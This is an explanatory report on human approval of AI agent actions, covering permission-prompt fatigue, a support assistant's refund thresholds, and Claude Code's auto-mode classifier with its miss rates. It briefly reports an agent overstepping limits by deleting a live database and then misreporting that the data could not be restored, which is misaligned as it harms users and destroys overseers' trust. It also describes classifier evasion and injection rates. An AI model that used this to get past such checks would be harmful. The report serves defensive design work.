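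These two results don't show that Letta Code is safer than Clawith, because the applications, models and attacks all differed. They also don't show how customers set up either product, because the researchers prepared both deployments themselves.

Incidents can show how a control fails, but not how often. Researchers publish an attack when it reveals something, and companies disclose a failure when they have to. If an employee at the kitchen company rejects a fraudulent $4,000 refund, nobody writes about it. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many agents are in use and how often their controls work.

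### Not knowing, misconfiguring and accepting the risk

A missing approval step looks much the same in source code whatever the reason for it, but the reason determines what would help.

| What happened at the kitchen company | What would help |
|---|---|
| The developer thought the library asked before refunds | A library that won't register a tool until the developer decides whether it needs approval |
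| The developer wrote an approval step, then pre-approved the tool by mistake | An automatic test that requests a $4,000 refund and fails if it goes through |
| The manager turned approval off because customers were waiting too long | A limit in the payment service, set by whoever would bear the loss |

There is suggestive evidence that some people don't know they have a duty. The maintainers of the QGIS server knew someone should confirm destructive calls and thought hosts generally did. Developers who put security rules in `CLAUDE.md` may believe Claude Code enforces them. But Yan didn't ask the developers what they believed, and some may have chosen a written instruction because it was better than nothing.

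Misconfiguration is easier to see when a product's control covers only some of the routes to the same action. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes in 152 of their 157 projects, such as when an agent could change a file through either a file tool or a shell. Tests could catch an unprotected route, but while 137 projects had conventional software tests, only 8 had tests that attack the agent with planted instructions or similar methods. Expertise isn't complete protection either. Zhu and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish agent libraries, have reported failures of network isolation during their own cybersecurity evaluations.

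There is also good evidence that some developers know about approval and decide against it. Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, which asks the user before tool calls. According to Yao and colleagues, Qwen Code's default mode replaces that prompt with a language model that judges each call. Its developers almost certainly knew about the prompt they replaced. Kilo Code, another coding tool, asks for approval in its planning and question modes but not in its default coding mode. Both choices may be sensible for programmers who would otherwise click "allow" over and over. More documentation wouldn't change these choices, because the developers already know about approval.

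None of these studies shows how common each reason is. To find out, researchers would have to ask developers why a control is missing, or watch them configure one. Accepting a risk is also different when someone else bears it. The kitchen company's manager can accept some losses on refunds in exchange for faster service, but a user who installs a coding agent with approval turned off may never learn that its makers accepted a similar risk with the user's files.

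## When to require human approval, and whether it prevents harm

The kitchen company's manager turned off approval for refunds because customers were waiting too long. Whether that was a mistake depends largely on how many bad refunds the staff would have caught. Under all four views on responsibility, a person still makes some decisions, and even a payment service with its own limits holds large refunds for an employee to review. If that employee approves everything, the approval step delays refunds without stopping any bad ones.

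### Choosing which calls need approval

Microsoft's four criteria for requiring approval apply to the support assistant as follows:

| Tool | Side effects | Data sensitivity | Reversibility | Scope of impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | None | A customer's complaint | Nothing to undo | One ticket |
| `search_orders` | None | Addresses and past purchases | Nothing to undo | One customer |
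| `issue_refund` | Pays out money | Order and payment details | Accounts can cancel it until the evening's bank transfer | One order |
| `send_email` | Speaks for the company | Anything the model has read | None | One recipient |

The criteria can conflict. The email tool is more dangerous than the refund tool if judged only by reversibility, and Microsoft gives no way to weigh one criterion against another. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, sorts actions into tiers and gives each tier a default control. Reading runs automatically, an email needs a person's approval of the exact message, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. Under these defaults, the company would have to approve about 200 emails a day. It could avoid most of that work by adding a tool that sends fixed templates without approval, so that staff approve only the emails the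 model writes itself.

None of this explains why the refund threshold should be $100. As a rough estimate, reviewing a refund is worth the cost when

$$a > \frac{c}{q\,r}$$

where $a$ is the amount, $c$ the cost of one review, $q$ the share of requests that are wrong, and $r$ the share of wrong requests that the reviewer catches. Suppose a review costs $2 of an employee's time, 4% of requests are wrong, and the employee catches half of those. The threshold is then $100. If the employee catches only 13.6%, as people did in an experiment described below, it rises to about $370. Poor reviewing is therefore a reason to send people fewer requests and to find other protection for the rest.

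The estimate leaves out the cost of making customers wait, but it shows why the accounts department should set the threshold. That department sees the losses and can find out the other numbers, while the developer who writes `amount >= 100` probably doesn't know any of them.

### The end user, the operator and the specialist

When an approval depends on what the user wants, the user is the right person to give it. If a customer who has ordered two grinders asks the assistant to cancel "the grinder", only she knows which one she means.

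The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the application, should decide whether to approve a customer's refund, because its employee can check the claim first, for example by asking for a photograph. A customer who claims that his $4,000 oven arrived with a cracked door will approve the refund whether or not that is true.

Some decisions need a specialist's approval. If a customer writes that the lid of her pressure cooker flew off, the assistant might draft an email telling her to fit a new seal and keep using it. The customer would approve that advice, and a support employee might too, but neither knows whether it is safe. Someone responsible for product safety should review the email before it is sent.

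Employees can also abuse an approval step, for example by opening a ticket for a friend and approving the refund themselves. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists separation of duties among the defences against insiders. Here, that would mean nobody approves a refund on a ticket they handled.

With a coding agent, one developer often fills all these roles. Most of the evidence on approval comes from such developers, who are trying to finish their own work when an approval prompt interrupts them. An employee whose job is to review refunds may judge approval requests better.

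### How people respond to permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't by themselves show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If 2 requests in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. Anthropic also points out that users do push back on some questions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But plans may be wrong more often than single commands.

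Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that habits change with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that some of the shift may only reflect people changing a default they disliked.

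Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed. That can work for a long programming task, where a mistake often takes a while to do damage, but not for a refund that goes through in a second.

The most direct evidence on whether people catch harmful calls is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

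The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result while explaining why it was making automatic review the default. Still, even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

Developers' own accounts of their habits are slightly more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who does read the requests called it "exhausting".

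Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among the others. Heavy users of agents might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents, and the difference remained. Among developers who review code carefully, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, about the same as the overall share. Neither survey used a random sample.

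Research from before AI agents found similar behaviour with other kinds of prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. They also cite work on habituation, the tendency to notice a security warning less each time it appears. Wu and colleagues add that people monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with something else. These studies make prompt fatigue plausible for agents but don't show how severe it is.

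Habituation may also affect people who review an agent's finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to open-source software over seven months. Their approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, while approval of human-written changes fell. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, though Yu thinks habituation fits the pattern better.

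People without software backgrounds did better in a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading their bank transactions. Participants who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. That is much better than 13.6%, but the sessions were short, unrequested actions were common, and every prompt described the action in plain language. Some participants may also have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

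Another group in the same study set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw, and they blocked only about 40% overall. Letting users set the rules therefore mostly postponed their decisions until the prompts appeared. This group had only 35 people, and Yan didn't assign all of them at random.

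### A thousand prompts, two of them harmful

Suppose the company requires approval for every tool call, and staff receive 1,000 prompts in less than two days. Two of the calls are harmful: a $900 refund for a mixer that isn't broken, and an email promising a warranty that the company doesn't offer. The table shows what staff might catch at the detection rates from the studies above, assuming they judge each call independently.

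| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmful calls caught, on average | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.1 | Over 99% |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 0.27 | 98% |
| 60% | Yan's participants who approved each action | 1.2 | 64% |
| 89% | Claude Code's classifier on the testers' commands | 1.8 | 21% |

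If staff also wrongly reject 1% of the harmless calls, about ten customers have to wait or complain. At the 13.6% rate, staff would make 37 mistaken rejections for every harmful call they caught, so they would soon learn that most rejections cause needless trouble.

At 15 seconds a prompt, the 1,000 decisions take a little over four hours. The company could spend the same time on 50 prompts at five minutes each, using code to select large refunds and emails in the model's own words. The average number of harmful calls caught is

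$$h \times s \times r$$

where $h$ is the number of harmful calls, $s$ the share of them that the selection includes, and $r$ the detection rate. If the 50 prompts include both harmful calls and staff now catch 60%, they stop 1.2 on average instead of 0.27. Even if the selection misses one of the two, they stop 0.6. At that detection rate, the selection has to include only about 23% of harmful calls to match the original arrangement, though every call it leaves out runs without review.

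This depends on people paying more attention when they see fewer prompts, and it is uncertain whether they do. Yan tested a third design, in which a model passed only 10 of the 18 actions to the participant, including all 7 unwanted ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the people who had to approve everything. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's experiment, the number of prompts did seem to matter, but even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts probably won't be enough if people can't tell what they are approving.

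### What the approver needs to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

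A prompt for the $4,000 oven could go wrong in a friendlier way: "The customer's oven arrived damaged and qualifies for a full refund. Approve?" This is the model's own summary. If the customer lied, or hid an instruction in the ticket, the summary will repeat the result with confidence. A more useful prompt would show the following:

```
REFUND $4,000.00 to the card used for order 48990
Item:              Restaurant oven, delivered 9 days ago
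Charged:           $4,000.00
Already refunded:  $0.00
Customer's claim:  "The door is cracked."
Photograph:        None
Can be cancelled:  Until 18:00 today, by the accounts department
```

The host's code fills in the prompt from the company's own records, except for the customer's claim, which appears as a quotation. The employee can see at once that there is no photograph, and that a mistake would be hard to correct after six o'clock. For an email, the prompt should show the full text and the actual address, because "reply to the customer" could describe a message to anyone.

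Approval requests should also put important facts where people look. Salerno and colleagues found that 31.8% of respondents check the file named in a request and 25.2% focus on the command or title, so the amount and the recipient belong in the first line. They also recommend letting users reject either one action or the whole approach. The employee may want the assistant to ask for a photograph and try again, or to stop offering refunds on this ticket. With a single "reject" button, the assistant has to guess which, and it could respond by requesting $3,900 instead.

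Some evidence suggests that concrete information helps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, though these developers may just be more careful. Better prompts also have limits. Yan's prompts already included the data, recipient or amount involved, yet participants who saw every action still approved 40% of the unwanted ones.

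### When a model approves instead of a person

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that offers them little transparency or control. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model called a classifier handles most prompts in place of the user.

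File reads and edits inside the project run without the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and external tools go through its two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, the classifier reasons about the call more carefully. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The same risk is a good reason not to show an employee only the model's summary. Claude Code asks a person to take over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

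In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. Its reported rates of missing harmful calls vary much more:

| Test | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
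| Independent stress test by Ji and colleagues | As high as 81% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of Anthropic's figures because it comes from real sessions, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" hadn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

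Ji, Li and colleagues ran the stress test in April (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports their 81% figure and that 36.8% of actions were outside the classifier's scope. The stress test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, which make consent especially hard to judge, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. The 81% therefore shows how badly the classifier can do when users are vague, and isn't an estimate for everyday use.

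Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. In a separate test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the classifier helps, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards. Willison (2026), replying to the prompt-injection result on his weblog, asks for more independent confirmation.

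Attackers can mislead classifiers of this kind, as Michael and Roesner note. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But having an inattentive person check the commands that the classifier allows might achieve little. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed in Anthropic's experiment, the testers had rejected only 6.

Users originally had to turn auto mode on. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan have started in it since version 2.1.283. Anthropic has therefore delegated approval to a classifier on behalf of anyone who has never opened the settings. Users can switch back, and administrators can turn the mode off for their organisation. A downloaded project can't turn it on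 through its own settings file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by its developers, separate from how capable it is. This default is a clear example, although Anthropic did publish its reasons and error rates.

Using a classifier also leaves the problem of choosing the right approver. Auto mode checks whether the user authorised an action, which makes sense when the user is a developer working on her own files. In the support assistant, the user is the customer asking for the $4,000 refund, so his authorisation shouldn't be enough. The company would have to give the classifier its refund policy and a way to check requests against it, but the ordinary price limit does most of that checking more reliably.

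### Mistakes that only a person would notice

The best argument for human approval is that people notice when an agent has misunderstood what they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

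Suppose a customer writes that her $4,000 oven came two weeks late and she would like "something back". The assistant requests a full refund. She bought the oven, the amount matches the price, and she has had no refund before, so every fixed rule allows it. An employee who reads the message would offer $100 and an apology. The company could write a rule for late deliveries, but that rule wouldn't catch misunderstandings about other things.

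This suggests asking people to approve the whole resolution of a ticket at once. "Refund $100 for late delivery and send this apology" is easier to judge than separate prompts for the refund and the email, and the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code may mean that people think about whole plans before answering. The resolution still has to state the exact amount, recipient and text, because approval of "make the customer happy" doesn't cover any particular refund.

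Approval also creates a record of who was accountable. According to UT Austin's slides, a coding agent on Replit erased a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then falsely claimed that the data couldn't be restored. The slides recommend keeping a receipt for each action that records who approved it, what they approved and what happened, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account. If the accounts department later questions the oven refund, the receipt shows which employee released it.

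Naming an employee on a receipt is fair only if they had a real chance to refuse. Someone who reviews 400 requests a day from one-line summaries will eventually approve a bad refund, and the receipt will make it look like their fault. The company should also record what the prompt showed and how many other requests were waiting. If nobody is available to approve a refund, the assistant should leave it unpaid and tell the customer when to expect an answer.
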